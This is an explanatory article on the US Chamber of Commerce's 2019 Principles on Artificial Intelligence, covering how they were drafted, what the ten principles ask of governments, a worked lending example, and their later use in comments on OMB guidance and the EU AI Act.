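# The US Chamber of Commerce's 2019 Principles on Artificial Intelligence

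## Who wrote the principles, and why in 2019

The Principles on Artificial Intelligence are ten recommendations to governments on regulating AI and supporting its development. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2019), the largest American business federation, released them on 23 September 2019. Its technology policy department, the Chamber Technology Engagement Center (C_TEC), issued them jointly with its department for regulation abroad, the Center for Global Regulatory Cooperation (GRC). The Principles have no legal force. They set out what a group of companies wanted from lawmakers and regulators when the United States had no general law on AI and the European Union had not yet proposed one.

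### The Chamber and C_TEC

The Chamber is a private federation that lobbies for business in Congress, before federal agencies, in the states and abroad. Despite its name, it is not part of any government. In a 2020 letter to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), *200313 Comments AI Regulatory Guidance OMB*, it claimed to represent the interests of more than three million businesses of all sizes and sectors.

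Technology firms have not always agreed with the Chamber. Ota reported in a 2018 profile for CQ Magazine, *Chamber's Liaison to Silicon Valley Battles 'Techlash'*, that Apple and Yahoo had left over the years, partly because of disputes about climate change. In December 2017 the Chamber supported the repeal of federal net neutrality rules, siding with internet providers such as AT&T and Comcast against Google and Facebook. Tim Day, the head of C_TEC, told Ota that the Chamber would never agree with the technology sector on everything, and that his job was to see that the sector's views were "at least considered".

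C_TEC grew out of an earlier effort to win these companies over. Williams (2015, *U.S. Chamber's tech outreach effort finds new advocate*) reported that Amanda Eversole, a former chief of staff at the Chamber, had taken charge of the Center for Advanced Technology and Innovation (CATI), its outreach programme to the technology sector. Day then joined CATI as vice president under Eversole, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Tim Day Joins US Chamber of Commerce as Center for Advanced Tech*. He had lobbied for NCR, which makes cash machines, and for its data-analysis spin-off Teradata.

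In a footnote to its *Comments of the Chamber Technology Engagement Center*, filed on 13 March 2017, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce called C_TEC "the successor to" CATI. The name probably changed less than a year earlier, since *Tim Day*, a speaker page from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, lists Day at CATI for an event on 14 April 2016.

Most of C_TEC's work happens in working groups, where member companies meet regularly to settle on common positions and plan how to advance them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page about the centre lists several other activities. C_TEC brings members of Congress together with company leaders. It hosts commissioners of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and other regulators, so member companies can meet them "off the record". It drafts model legislation, complete bills that a legislator can take up, and explains it to lawmakers and their staff.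 It also publishes economic research and commissions opinion polls. After a large cyberattack exploited internet-connected devices in October 2016, C_TEC used a new poll to argue that most people still saw benefits in the devices.

That poll appears in the March 2017 filing, in which C_TEC advised the Department of Commerce on the Internet of Things, the network of connected cars, appliances and machines. C_TEC argued that new regulations were unnecessary and might do harm. It asked for voluntary standards led by industry, flexible security measures matched to risk, and free movement of data across borders, and it warned against fragmented rules. All of these positions reappear in the AI Principles two and a half years later. The Chamber's members already had a general position on new technologies, and in 2019 they adapted it to AI.

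### From working group to published text

In October 2017 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2017) listed AI among the subjects that C_TEC's working groups would take up in the following year. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2019) did not announce a dedicated AI Working Group until 26 July 2019. Its co-chairs were Addie Cooke of the consultancy Accenture and Pamela Walker of Splunk, a maker of data-analysis software. The vice-chairs were Lisa Fletcher of Clarifai, an image-recognition company, and Mark O'Riley of IBM. The group was to educate lawmakers and the public about AI and advocate policies that would let it flourish.

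The Chamber described the group as a diverse set of industries, but its leadership was narrower. The four leaders all worked for employers that sell technology or advice about it, and none came from a bank, hospital or retailer that mainly buys AI. All four were policy or legal staff, not engineers. This is normal for a lobbying body, but it affects how the principles should be read.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce released the Principles eight weeks after that announcement. It said it wrote them "in collaboration with more than 50" member companies of all sizes and sectors. Barone, who co-wrote a note on the release for the law firm Akin Gump, also reported that more than 50 companies contributed to the drafting.

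Neither account credits the AI Working Group. The group could plausibly have written the text, since it worked on the same subject in the same department at the same time, and its members very probably had some part in it. But the Chamber named no drafting body for the AI principles, although it had named one for a similar document. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AV Policy Principles* (2019), published on 2 August 2019, between the launch of the AI group and the release of the Principles, sets out five principles on automated vehicles. It names C_TEC's Autonomous Vehicle Working Group, made up of 65 companies and trade associations, as the developer.

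The Chamber's announcement named none of the 50 or more companies that contributed, and there is no published list of all the contributors. It is also not publicly known who wrote the first draft, which companies asked for which provisions, or what they gave up to reach agreement. Without the names, outsiders cannot check the claim that the contributors represented all sizes and sectors of American business. They could be a fair cross-section of the Chamber's membership or mostly large technology firms.

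The sixth principle, which asks governments to release their data in machine-readable form, has a visible link to Day, the head of C_TEC, who had worked on this demand for years. Ota reported that Day had helped to organise the Data Coalition, a group that campaigned for such releases, before joining the Chamber. This does not prove that Day wrote the passage, since open data was a popular cause among technology companies generally.

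### Two departments, two audiences

C_TEC and GRC released the ten principles jointly, but addressed different audiences. Day presented them as a guide for "federal, state, and local policymakers", C_TEC's usual audience. Sean Heather, who leads GRC, addressed "foreign capitals" and invited them to treat the Chamber as a partner.

GRC works more broadly on trade and regulation. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Center for Global Regulatory Cooperation* page, it encourages governments to cooperate on rules and to consult the companies concerned, and it opposes laws that force firms to store data inside a country. AmCham Latvia, the American chamber of commerce in Latvia, republished the announcement and added that the Principles were a starting point for the Chamber's international AI practice, which would be part of a GRC programme called Project Data Driven Innovation. American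 chambers abroad gave the text a distribution network. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comments concerning the European Commission's Proposed Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), which list a GRC director as the contact, put the number of these chambers at more than 100.

The division of work between the departments was never strict. C_TEC had discussed foreign data laws in its 2017 filing, and it wrote its July 2019 letter on technical standards, discussed below, on behalf of the Chamber's International Division as well as itself. Still, the arrangement helps explain why the Principles devote one whole principle to cross-border data and another to international standards. There would have been less reason to do so in a text meant only for Congress.

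### Why 2019

The federal government had begun to make decisions about AI that year, and the Chamber wanted to influence them. On 11 February 2019, President Trump signed an executive order, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. According to the National Law Review's *New Executive Order on Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, it directed agencies that fund research to treat AI as a priority and gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) deadlines for follow-up work. OMB's tasks included writing guidance within 180 days for federal agencies on regulating AI in the private sector. That deadline passed in August, but OMB didn't publish its draft until January 2020. The Chamber released the Principles between those dates, while officials were still working on the guidance.

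The order also led the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, to draft a plan for AI standards. In a letter of 19 July 2019, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2019) welcomed the draft. C_TEC praised its commitment to voluntary, consensus-based standards driven by the private sector. It asked agencies to consider existing rules before starting anything new, and wanted even ethical standards to stay voluntary and be led by bodies outside the federal government. The AI Working Group launched a week later, so the main lines of the Principles were in place before it began.

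The other important event took place in Paris on 22 May 2019, when the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich democracies, adopted its non-binding Recommendation on AI. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes it as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It consists of five principles for trustworthy AI and five recommendations for public policy, according to the United States Council for International Business (USCIB, 2019), a business association separate from the Chamber. The OECD's 36 members signed up, together with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. Business was involved through USCIB members, who sat in the group of more than 50 experts that prepared the principles.

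The Chamber endorsed the OECD Recommendation in the announcement of its own Principles, stressing that the United States had led the drafting of the Recommendation and that the standard was flexible. Because the Chamber criticised foreign regulation, opponents could say that it wanted no rules at all. It could now answer by pointing to an international text that dozens of governments had signed. The Chamber also adopted some of the OECD's language. The first of the Principles lists transparency, explainability, fairness and accountability as values of trustworthy AI, and the Chamber's March 2020 letter to OMB lists the same four, in the same order, when describing the OECD's approach.

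C_TEC had meanwhile used a similar method on other subjects. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Section by section summary* (2019), dated 13 February, accompanied a model privacy bill for Congress. The Chamber said it had worked with nearly 200 organisations on the draft. The bill would have let consumers have their data deleted or stop businesses from sharing it. The FTC would have enforced the bill, which would have replaced 50 different state laws with one national framework. The automated-vehicle principles followed in August and the AI Principles in September. Each time, the Chamber gathered its members' views, combined them into one text and presented it to policymakers as the position of business as a whole.

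Unlike with privacy, the Chamber offered no bill on AI and recommended voluntary mechanisms instead. Day had said of privacy that "voluntary standards are no longer enough" and called for a federal statute. The most likely explanation for the difference is that California had already passed a privacy law, so companies faced binding rules whatever Congress did and preferred a single federal law to many state ones. No state had a comparable general law on AI in 2019.

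### The regulatory vocabulary

Four terms recur throughout the Chamber's work on AI, and each has a fairly precise meaning.

*Risk-based regulation* means rules that get stricter as the harm a particular use of AI could do increases. Software that recommends films would face few requirements or none, while software that helps diagnose cancer would face many, even if both used the same technology. The effect of such rules depends on how regulators measure risk. In its letter to OMB, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce proposed considering threats to life, critical infrastructure and financial stability, as well as concrete harm to individuals. It also wanted agencies to compare an AI system with whatever it replaces, including human judgement, so that a flawed system might still be acceptable if people did the job worse.

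*Sector-specific regulation* means separate rules for fields such as banking, medicine or transport, usually from the regulators already in charge of them. The alternative is a horizontal law, a single statute covering AI in every field. The Chamber's example of the sectoral approach was the Department of Transportation's guidance on automated vehicles, which the department had revised several times as the technology changed. Sector-specific rules can also be risk-based, and so can a horizontal law, as the EU's later AI Act is.

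*Preemption* means that federal law overrides state or local law. The Chamber had supported it for self-driving cars. A bill that the House of Representatives passed in September 2017 would have barred states and localities from regulating the design, construction or performance of these vehicles. The Principles do not use the word. They ask governments only to avoid a "patchwork" of AI policies below the national level, which in the Chamber's usage means laws that differ from one state or city to the next. Preemption is one way to prevent this, but states could also coordinate their laws voluntarily or pass none.

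*Interoperability* originally meant that devices and software from different makers could work together, and C_TEC mainly used the word that way in 2017. In regulation, it means that one product or compliance process can satisfy the rules of different jurisdictions, even if those rules aren't identical. For instance, a company might test a system once and submit the same results in Washington and Brussels, if each government accepted the other's test methods.

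## What the ten principles ask governments to do

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce gave each of the ten principles a heading and a single paragraph, and did not rank or group them. Three cover how governments should regulate AI, five cover what governments should provide so that companies can develop and use it, and two cover how one country's policy should fit with another's.

The text uses "should" for nearly every request and its firmest word, "must", only three times, for consultation and companies' property. Under the principles, governments must work with companies, academics and civil society, must ensure full respect for intellectual property, and must not make companies hand over source code, algorithms or data sets.

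### How to regulate

Under the heading "Recognize Trustworthy AI is a Partnership", the Chamber argues that AI is too complex and changes too fast for governments alone to make it trustworthy. It ends by asking for a transparent, voluntary process with many stakeholders to drive any governance framework. Read literally, this would give companies a great deal of power, because they could leave a voluntary process but would be bound by a statute whether or not they agreed to it. The Chamber goes on to set conditions for regulation, though, so it can hardly have meant that every rule needs industry's consent. It was more likely stating a preference about who shapes the rules.

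In its principle on existing law, the Chamber says that AI "does not exist in a legal vacuum". A bank that turns people away because of their race breaks the law whether a loan officer or a computer model makes the decision. The Chamber therefore wants policymakers to review existing laws before writing new ones. It recommends sector-specific regulation for questions those laws do not settle. It also wants governments to remove or change rules that hold AI back.

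The Chamber wrote that governments "should consider maintaining" a sector-specific approach, which is more cautious than the "should adopt" in the law firm Hunton's summary, *U.S. Chamber of Commerce Releases Principles on Artificial Intelligence*. The Chamber also wrote that activities involving AI are "often" accountable under existing laws, which implies that some are not.

In the same principle, the Chamber asked governments to avoid a patchwork and to coordinate with each other. It did not demand preemption outright. A year earlier, its Privacy Principles, published as *Roadmap for Federal Policymakers Offered After U.S. Chamber Led Industry-Wide Discussion*, had called for a federal privacy framework that "preempts state law". The AI clause is much weaker than that, and weaker still than the moratorium of 2025.

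The Chamber wants uniformity because, as it told OMB, differing laws complicate compliance, discourage innovation and confuse consumers (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2020). One drawback of uniformity is that states can legislate faster than the federal government can make rules, as Laura Moy of Georgetown University pointed out in Axios' *Businesses push for national privacy rules* (2018). Eight states had already passed laws on data breaches that year, while Congress had failed for years to agree on a single standard.

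The third principle, the longest of the ten, covers risk-based regulation. The Chamber wants governments to regulate particular uses of AI and avoid prescriptive requirements, citing the pace of technological change and the danger of "stifling innovation." A detailed rule about how to build a model may be out of date before it takes effect, and companies may drop useful products to avoid the cost of complying.

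The Chamber would rely heavily on "accountability mechanisms", such as audits, impact assessments and certificates, which it wants industry to lead and companies to adopt voluntarily. In *NTIA AI Accountability 6 12 23* (2023), its comments to a federal agency that advises the president on telecommunications, the Chamber later objected to compulsory audits by outside parties, arguing that the field still lacked settled methods and enough qualified auditors. That is a fair reason to delay compulsory audits, but even with better methods, careless companies could stay out of a voluntary scheme, and those that joined would probably be the careful ones.

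### A test for new rules

Together, the principles on existing law and on risk amount to a test that a proposed rule would have to pass. The Chamber did not publish this test as a checklist, so the order below is a reconstruction from conditions spread over two paragraphs.

1. Existing law leaves a gap.
2. The use of AI is high-risk.
3. The harm to individuals is concrete, and someone can link it empirically to the use of AI.
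4. The rule is specific and narrowly tailored to that use.
5. The benefits of the rule outweigh the economic and social benefits that it would forfeit.

The third condition involves some interpretation. The Chamber uses the phrase "empirically linked" to describe the harms that voluntary mechanisms should address, and does not repeat it in the sentence on regulation. But it would be odd for binding rules to cover more harms than voluntary ones. In its letter to OMB, the Chamber also asked federal agencies to concentrate on harms that could be "empirically linked to discrimination", which supports this reading.

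To see how the test works, suppose a bank replaces its loan officers with a model trained on the bank's past lending. The model treats frequent changes of address as a warning sign. It refuses 2,000 of 10,000 applicants in a year, including 300 who would have repaid. Black and Hispanic applicants are heavily overrepresented among the 300. A legislator proposes requiring lenders to check their models for wrongful refusals.

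*Existing law.* The Equal Credit Opportunity Act already forbids the bank to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex or age, and requires it to give refused applicants specific reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, stated in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) that lenders must give these reasons even if their model is too opaque to explain. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists this circular as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, but the duty to give reasons comes from the Act itself. The bank would have to tell applicants that their changes of address had counted against them.

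A Massachusetts case supports the Chamber's view that such laws can apply to AI, because the state relied on consumer protection and fair lending law and needed no AI statute. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts Office of the Attorney General (2025, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*). Earnest's model had used the average default rate of each applicant's college, which, according to the attorney general, penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. The office also alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for such effects and had sent applicants inaccurate reasons for refusal. The settlement required Earnest to stop using the variable, adopt written policies on AI and report regularly on its compliance.

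The difficulty is that existing law changes. The hypothetical bank did not intend to discriminate. Until 2026, the federal regulation under ECOA contained an "effects test", which could make a practice unlawful because of its results, even if they were unintended, unless the lender could justify it. The CFPB removed the test in a rule of 22 April 2026 (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The change took effect on 21 July, and the parties to a lawsuit against it will be filing arguments until January 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). Rouzer (2026) announced a second suit on 29 October in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

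In 2019 federal law arguably covered the bank's model, but as of December 2026 it has a gap that only some states' laws may fill. As worded, the Principles could justify a new rule to fill that gap. The Chamber would probably disagree, since it warned OMB in 2020 against extending liability for unintended disparities. The Principles do not explain how to tell a gap that lawmakers overlooked from one they created on purpose.

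The Principles do not list high-risk uses. A credit model would very likely qualify, because someone who is refused a loan can lose a home or a business.

*Concrete harm with an empirical link.* Being refused a loan is a concrete enough harm, but proving that the refusal was wrong is harder. Rejected applicants never get the chance to repay, so the bank's records can't identify the 300 who were wrongly refused. To find them, the bank could lend to a random sample of the applicants its model rejects, or trace how rejected applicants handled loans from other lenders. It could then rerun the model without the address variable to check whether that variable caused the wrongful refusals. The bank is well placed to do all this, but an outside researcher would need access to its model and records.

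*Narrowness.* A duty to test credit models would do better here than a duty on everyone who uses AI to test everything.

The model may do well when compared with human judgement, as the Chamber recommended to OMB. If the loan officers used to refuse 450 good applicants a year and the model refuses 300, the model is an improvement, and a rule so costly that the bank went back to loan officers would add 150 wrongful refusals. If testing is cheap and cuts the number from 300 to 200, a rule requiring it is easily justified by the same comparison. Totals can hide a problem, though, because the model's 300 mistakes may fall mostly on one group, while the loan officers' 450 were spread more evenly.

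A spam filter is technically similar, since it also learns from past examples to sort cases into two groups. When it makes a mistake, a message ends up in the wrong folder. A proposal to require testing of every filter would fail the second condition, and the later conditions would hardly matter. The result could change if a hospital used the same software to sort messages from patients.

### Harms that are hard to prove

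A determined investigator could find the individuals the lender harmed. The test is much harder to pass when a harm is spread thinly over many people, is new, or has not happened yet. If hundreds of lenders bought the same model from one supplier, every bank might turn away the people the model misjudged, yet no single refusal would look unusual.

*Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) compares the harms of AI to public health harms. People may not notice them, researchers may struggle to measure them, and some take a long time to appear. Companies do not necessarily bear these harms themselves. These are arguments for rules that apply before any damage occurs. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) argues that it makes little sense to speak of "risks" for some new systems, because neither the harm nor its probability is known. This objection applies to both the EU's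 AI Act and the Chamber's approach, but requiring empirical proof makes the problem worse.

The Chamber had proposed a similar limit for privacy law in 2018, allowing enforcement only where there was concrete harm to individuals. Axios noted that this would give government less power to make companies prevent data breaches, for instance by fining those with poor security before a breach occurred.

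Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, accept that policymakers need evidence but warn that too high a standard of evidence leads them to neglect some risks systematically. They point out that defenders of tobacco in the 1960s and of fossil fuels in the 1980s also called for more evidence, which helped to delay regulation. This history does not show that the Chamber's motive was to delay regulation. More usefully, Casper and his colleagues suggest that governments begin with rules that produce evidence by making risks easier to identify and study.

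Government Transformation's *AI Safety Report warns governments risk falling behind accelerating capabilities* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that wait may expose people to harm, and governments that act without understanding the technology may respond badly. The Chamber worried mainly about the second danger. When the federal agency asked in 2023 how accountability mechanisms could deal with systemic or collective harms, the Chamber answered that companies already had strong legal and reputational reasons to avoid harm, and recommended voluntary frameworks. Those incentives work well when the public can trace a harm to a company, but they are weakest for the diffuse harms the agency was asking about.

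### What governments should supply

The next five principles are mostly requests for money, people, data and legal protection. The Chamber asks governments to fund basic science and trustworthy AI research, partner with leading companies, and recognise that research crosses borders. It also asks for testbeds and regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials in which a regulator relaxes some rules for a new product. The letter to OMB mentions waivers and exemptions in this context, so the requests for investment include a form of deregulation.

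The workforce principle is vaguer. The Chamber says governments should work with businesses and universities to prepare people for AI, and should "attract and retain global and diverse talent", which in the United States presumably means admitting more skilled immigrants. It mentions "some challenges" for workers but does not name unemployment as one of them or propose who should pay for training.

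The Chamber is more specific about government data. It wants machine-readable formats, more digitisation, standard documentation and extra funding at every level of government, with privacy and security protections that match the risk. AI needs large data sets, and in 2020 the Chamber added that free public data would especially help small businesses.

On privacy, the Chamber acknowledges that reusing personal data to build AI may affect consumers. It asks for "robust but flexible" rules that let companies collect, keep and process data while preserving consumers' rights. For details it refers policymakers to its Privacy Principles, which are considerably tougher on the states than the AI text. The Privacy Principles call for preemption of state laws, enforcement by regulators alone, with no right for individuals to sue, and a chance for companies to correct violations before being punished.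 A government that followed them would therefore preempt state laws at least on the personal data that many AI systems depend on.

The Privacy Principles also call for the same rules in every industry, whereas the AI Principles favour separate rules for each. The two positions are compatible if the aim is to keep compliance predictable. Many industries already had regulators who could deal with AI, while on privacy the Chamber feared fifty different state laws.

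In the principle on intellectual property, the Chamber supports open research and open-source software but also demands strict enforcement of property rights. It says governments should not compel access to source code, algorithms or data sets. Some of this may have been aimed at foreign governments that demand technology as a condition of entering their markets. But the Chamber repeated the ban in its letter to OMB and applied it to American agencies, saying it was needed to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. A competitor that obtained a lender's model, for example, could copy years of work.

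This is in tension with the first principle's call for transparency. In the same letter, the Chamber wrote that experts, including officials conducting oversight or an audit, should be able to understand at some level why an algorithm made a decision. The bank in the example could meet part of that aim without giving up its model, by explaining each refusal, publishing test results, or running test cases that a regulator supplied. But the regulator may doubt the bank's explanation. Some methods of explaining an opaque model only approximate what the model does, as the CFPB noted in its 2022 circular, so someone has to check the explanations against the model itself. If officials cannot demand access, they depend on the company for that check and for much of the evidence that the third condition of the test requires.

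### How to fit with other countries

The last two principles are about trade as much as AI. The Chamber asks governments to "steadfastly commit" to letting data cross borders, and calls data localisation, the requirement to keep data inside a country, a barrier to market access. Its argument is based on cloud computing, which lets small companies use advanced AI by renting computing power from large data centres, often abroad. They lose some of this access if their data must stay in the country. A bank with customers in several countries would also have trouble training one model on all its records. The Chamber gives no exceptions, such as for national security or for countries with weak privacy protection.

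The Chamber titled the tenth principle "Abide by International Standards", but the text only asks governments to support voluntary consensus standards in recognised international bodies and use them "on a voluntary basis wherever possible". Hunton's summary leaves out the word "voluntary", which matters because a government could also make an industry standard compulsory by law. The Chamber told OMB that it favours voluntary standards because they can develop along with the technology. They could also give companies the interoperability they want. Since industry would lead the drafting, companies would have a large say in what counts as passing the tests they face.

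### What the text leaves out

The Principles impose no duties on companies. The Chamber asks that accountability mechanisms recognise the different roles companies play, but does not say whether the bank or the supplier of its model should be held responsible for the 300 refusals. It first wrote in 2023 that developers should not be able to shift the whole burden onto customers who use a system as instructed.

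The principles also don't cover how any new AI rule would be enforced, and they specify no regulator, penalty or remedy. Where existing law applies, it can already be enforced, as Earnest found. A voluntary mechanism can't be enforced unless a company makes a promise that is binding under another law.

The missing definition of high risk is a more immediate problem because much of the third principle depends on it. Two agencies could rate the same credit model differently and both claim to be following the Chamber's advice. Within six months, the Chamber itself asked OMB for guidelines defining risk so that agencies would not diverge widely.

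The Chamber wrote about harm to individuals but did not discuss catastrophic risks, such as AI systems that might escape human control or help someone carry out an attack with mass casualties. A regulator who wanted to act on such dangers in advance would have to argue from experiments, forecasts and near misses. The Chamber does not say whether it would accept these as an empirical link.

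## How the principles were received and used, 2019 to 2022

The release drew little attention except from technology policy professionals, and most of what they published repeated the Chamber's own account. Polit, writing for MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, quoted Tim Day from the press release and listed the ten headings. Hunton and Akin Gump paraphrased each principle, and AmCham Latvia reposted the announcement. Akin Gump came nearest to commentary in its alert of 1 October, *U.S. Chamber's AI Principles Latest Industry Effort to Push Policy* (2019), which called the Principles "just the latest sign" that concern about AI policy stretched across industries. The firm also wrote that the text "will be a guiding framework" for all levels of government, though this was more the Chamber's hope than a fact.

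The document itself seems to have drawn little published criticism. Critics addressed the same ideas a few months later, after the White House proposed them as government policy.

### Other industry principles

Another business group, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), had already issued AI principles in October 2017. Its members include Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, Intel and Microsoft. According to Inside Privacy's *Information Technology Industry Council Releases Artificial Intelligence Principles*, ITI wrote separate recommendations for industry, for governments and for partnerships between them. It accepted that technology companies are obliged to minimise the risks of AI, including harmful bias that arises from data. Neither document had legal force, but outsiders could hold ITI's members to that obligation. The Chamber addressed all ten of its principles to governments.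 It may have found duties for companies harder to agree on, because its members include both sellers and buyers of AI, who have opposite interests in who is held responsible for a failure.

The Principles are much closer to a letter that Business Roundtable (2019), an association of chief executives, sent to NIST in June 2019. Business Roundtable proposed three principles: government should work with the private sector, standards should reflect the differences between industries, and the United States should take an active part in international standards bodies. It also asked for access to federal data sets and warned against setting standards too early. All of this reappears in the Chamber's text three months later. The Chamber added principles on risk, the workforce, intellectual property and cross-border data, but large American companies already shared its core position.

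### The letter on the OMB guidance

The Office of Management and Budget (2020) published its draft guidance on private-sector AI in January 2020 and took comments until 13 March. In *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Vought (2020), then OMB's acting director, told agencies to avoid a precautionary approach that held AI to an "impossibly high standard" and to consider new rules only after deciding that federal regulation was necessary. The draft also included three alternatives to regulation: sector-specific guidance, pilot programmes with exemptions from existing rules, and voluntary consensus standards.

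The U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed its letter on the last day. It strongly endorsed the draft, which it said "shares a similar perspective" with the Principles. It wrote that agencies should first ask whether AI needs any specific action, then whether something short of regulation would do, and only then start making rules.

Much of the letter turns the Principles into instructions an agency could follow. The Chamber supplied the risk factors that the 2019 text lacks and asked agencies to distinguish the company that designs a system from the one that operates it. It also argued that removing bias from a model may sometimes be technically impossible, and recommended mitigation, safeguards and monitoring after deployment.

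The Chamber went further on two subjects than it had in 2019. It cautioned against any agency action that "extends a disparate impact standard", meaning liability for unequal outcomes without proof of intent. The letter gives no reason, but the Chamber presumably feared lawsuits over unequal outcomes that nobody intended. Models usually discriminate without anyone intending it, as the hypothetical bank's model did.

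Vought's draft also allowed agencies to preempt "inconsistent, burdensome, and duplicative" state laws that prevent a national market. The Chamber agreed, and thought preemption might be inappropriate only in some industries that states already regulate thoroughly. It named none, but insurance is the obvious candidate. The Chamber now favored preemption as the default for AI, six months after its Principles had asked governments only to avoid a patchwork of regulations.

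### Did the Chamber influence the guidance?

The Principles and the draft both drew on older rules, so their similarity does not show that the Chamber shaped the draft. Executive Order 12866 has required agencies since 1993 to weigh costs against benefits, and a 1995 law requires them to use voluntary consensus standards in place of the government's own unless this is unlawful or impractical. Vought cited both the order and the law. The Chamber's most distinctive phrase, "empirically linked", does not appear in the draft. To show influence, one would need records of contact between the Chamber and OMB in late 2019, earlier drafts that changed after such contact, or an official's account of the drafting.

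The evidence is better for the final version, Vought's *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2020), issued on 17 November, because readers can compare the text before and after the Chamber's letter. Other groups also requested changes, so the table also shows where Business Roundtable made a similar point in its comments on the draft.

| The Chamber's position, March 2020 | OMB's final text, November 2020 | Similar point from Business Roundtable? |
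|---|---|---|
| Independent agencies, such as the FTC, should follow the guidance | Covers independent agencies | No |
| Agencies should articulate a "clear public policy need" before regulating | Adds the same phrase | Yes |
| Rules should be technology-neutral | Adds this | No |
| Lay people should understand how a system works, and experts why it made a decision | Adds this | No |
| Nobody can guarantee that a system is resilient | Replaces "guaranteeing" with "providing" | Yes |
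| The US should work with other governments to limit regulatory divergences | Adds this | Yes |
| Agencies should not assume that AI will harm competition | Keeps the disputed warning and adds others | No |
| Agencies should submit their plans by the end of 2020 | Sets a deadline of 17 May 2021 | No |
| Agencies should not extend disparate-impact standards | Does not address the standard | No |

The addition on explaining decisions is the strongest sign of the Chamber's influence. The Chamber had divided transparency into "understandability" for non-technical people and "interpretability" for experts, who should be able to see why an algorithm "made a given decision". The draft has nothing like this, but the final text has the same division and also uses the phrase "made a given decision". OMB's staff probably took the passage from the Chamber's letter, unless another commenter had proposed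 it in similar terms, which the rest of the docket would show.

OMB was less accommodating on competition. It kept a warning that companies could use AI in ways that favour incumbents over new entrants, despite the Chamber's "strong concern" about it. It also told agencies that when they rely on private-sector work, such as industry standards, they must not help incumbents entrench themselves or put up barriers to entry. This limits one of the Chamber's preferred tools, since established companies can usually spare more staff for standards committees than start-ups can.

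### Objections to the guidance

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, commented on the same day as the Chamber and wanted firm rules. EPIC (2020) asked OMB to prohibit secret profiling and unitary scoring, to require transparency in automated decisions about people, and to extend the guidance to the government's own use of AI. In a filing to another body that September, EPIC described a unitary score as a general-purpose score that a national government gives its citizens or residents.

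The Chamber's approach required someone to identify a concrete harm before the government restricted a use of AI. EPIC, by contrast, regarded some uses as wrong in themselves and wanted them banned without proof of harm. Such a ban protects people against harms that are hard to measure, but it can also be too broad. A ban on "secret profiling" might cover fraud detection, which works partly because fraudsters do not know what triggers it. OMB adopted neither of the prohibitions EPIC wanted and left government use out of the guidance.

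Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms*, a later critique of OMB's guidance, does not mention the Chamber, but much of it applies to the Principles. Brookings, a Washington think tank, approved of the sector-specific and risk-based approach. It objected that OMB had framed sensible principles as a checklist for agencies to complete before they could make any rule. Brookings argued that this would favour the status quo even where regulators already knew they needed to act, as with hiring software or medical devices that companies update with new data. It also doubted whether OMB's small review office had the expertise to judge AI rules.

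Each of the conditions for regulation in the Principles is reasonable on its own, but together they put the whole burden of proof on whoever wants a rule. The Chamber did not ask for comparable proof that voluntary measures work.

### In Brussels

In the United States the Chamber was supporting an administration that already wanted little regulation, but the European Commission intended to legislate. Its 2020 White Paper on AI proposed binding requirements for "high risk" uses. Razis (2020), then a director at GRC, summarised the Chamber's response that June and referred readers to the Principles. The Chamber wanted the Commission to review existing laws first and to prioritise investment over an ambitious new framework. It asked for evidence that a lack of trust was holding AI back and that regulation would increase trust. It also objected to labelling entire sectors high-risk, because risk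 varies by use.

The Commission proposed the AI Act anyway in April 2021. When the U.S. Chamber of Commerce commented in August, it listed all ten principles at the start and offered them as a "guidepost". By then it had largely stopped arguing about whether to have a law and was trying to improve the proposed one. It commended the risk-based framework and the short list of high-risk uses. In 2020 it had warned that conformity assessment, a check that a product meets legal requirements before it goes on sale, could become a bottleneck. In its 2021 comments, it praised the Commission for relying on companies to assess themselves.

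Its remaining objections follow the Principles closely:

- The Act would give regulators "full access" to companies' data sets and, under certain conditions, to source code. The Chamber wanted these powers removed, arguing that regulators are targets for hackers and should test what a system produces. Failing that, it would accept limited access in the most serious cases, but never to source code.
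- The proposal required training data to be "free of errors", which the Chamber called technically infeasible. People who label data by hand will always disagree about some cases.
- Meeting the requirements would cost too much for small firms. The Chamber cited a study for the Commission that put the cost of setting up a quality management system at up to €400,000.
- Fines should depend on a company's revenue in the EU and not on its worldwide turnover.

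The Chamber also feared a patchwork of rules in Europe, where each member state would enforce the EU's AI Act through its own authorities. It proposed making the opinions of a new European AI board binding on all of them so that companies would face one interpretation of the law, even though this would strengthen a central regulator.

The Chamber's filings could also support each other. In March 2020 it urged OMB to cooperate with foreign governments and limit regulatory divergences, and the final guidance included a passage to that effect. In its August 2021 submission to the Commission, the Chamber cited that guidance as American policy.

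### Standards and trade

The Chamber found NIST easier to work with, since NIST writes voluntary guidance and cannot fine anyone. Bradley (2020), the Chamber's chief policy officer, commented that October on a NIST draft about explainable AI. He thought the draft went too far in saying that AI systems are obliged to explain their outputs, because many uses need no explanation and the market can often decide. He made an exception for decisions that significantly affect someone's life, such as those about employment. He applied the Principles' reasoning throughout, without naming them.

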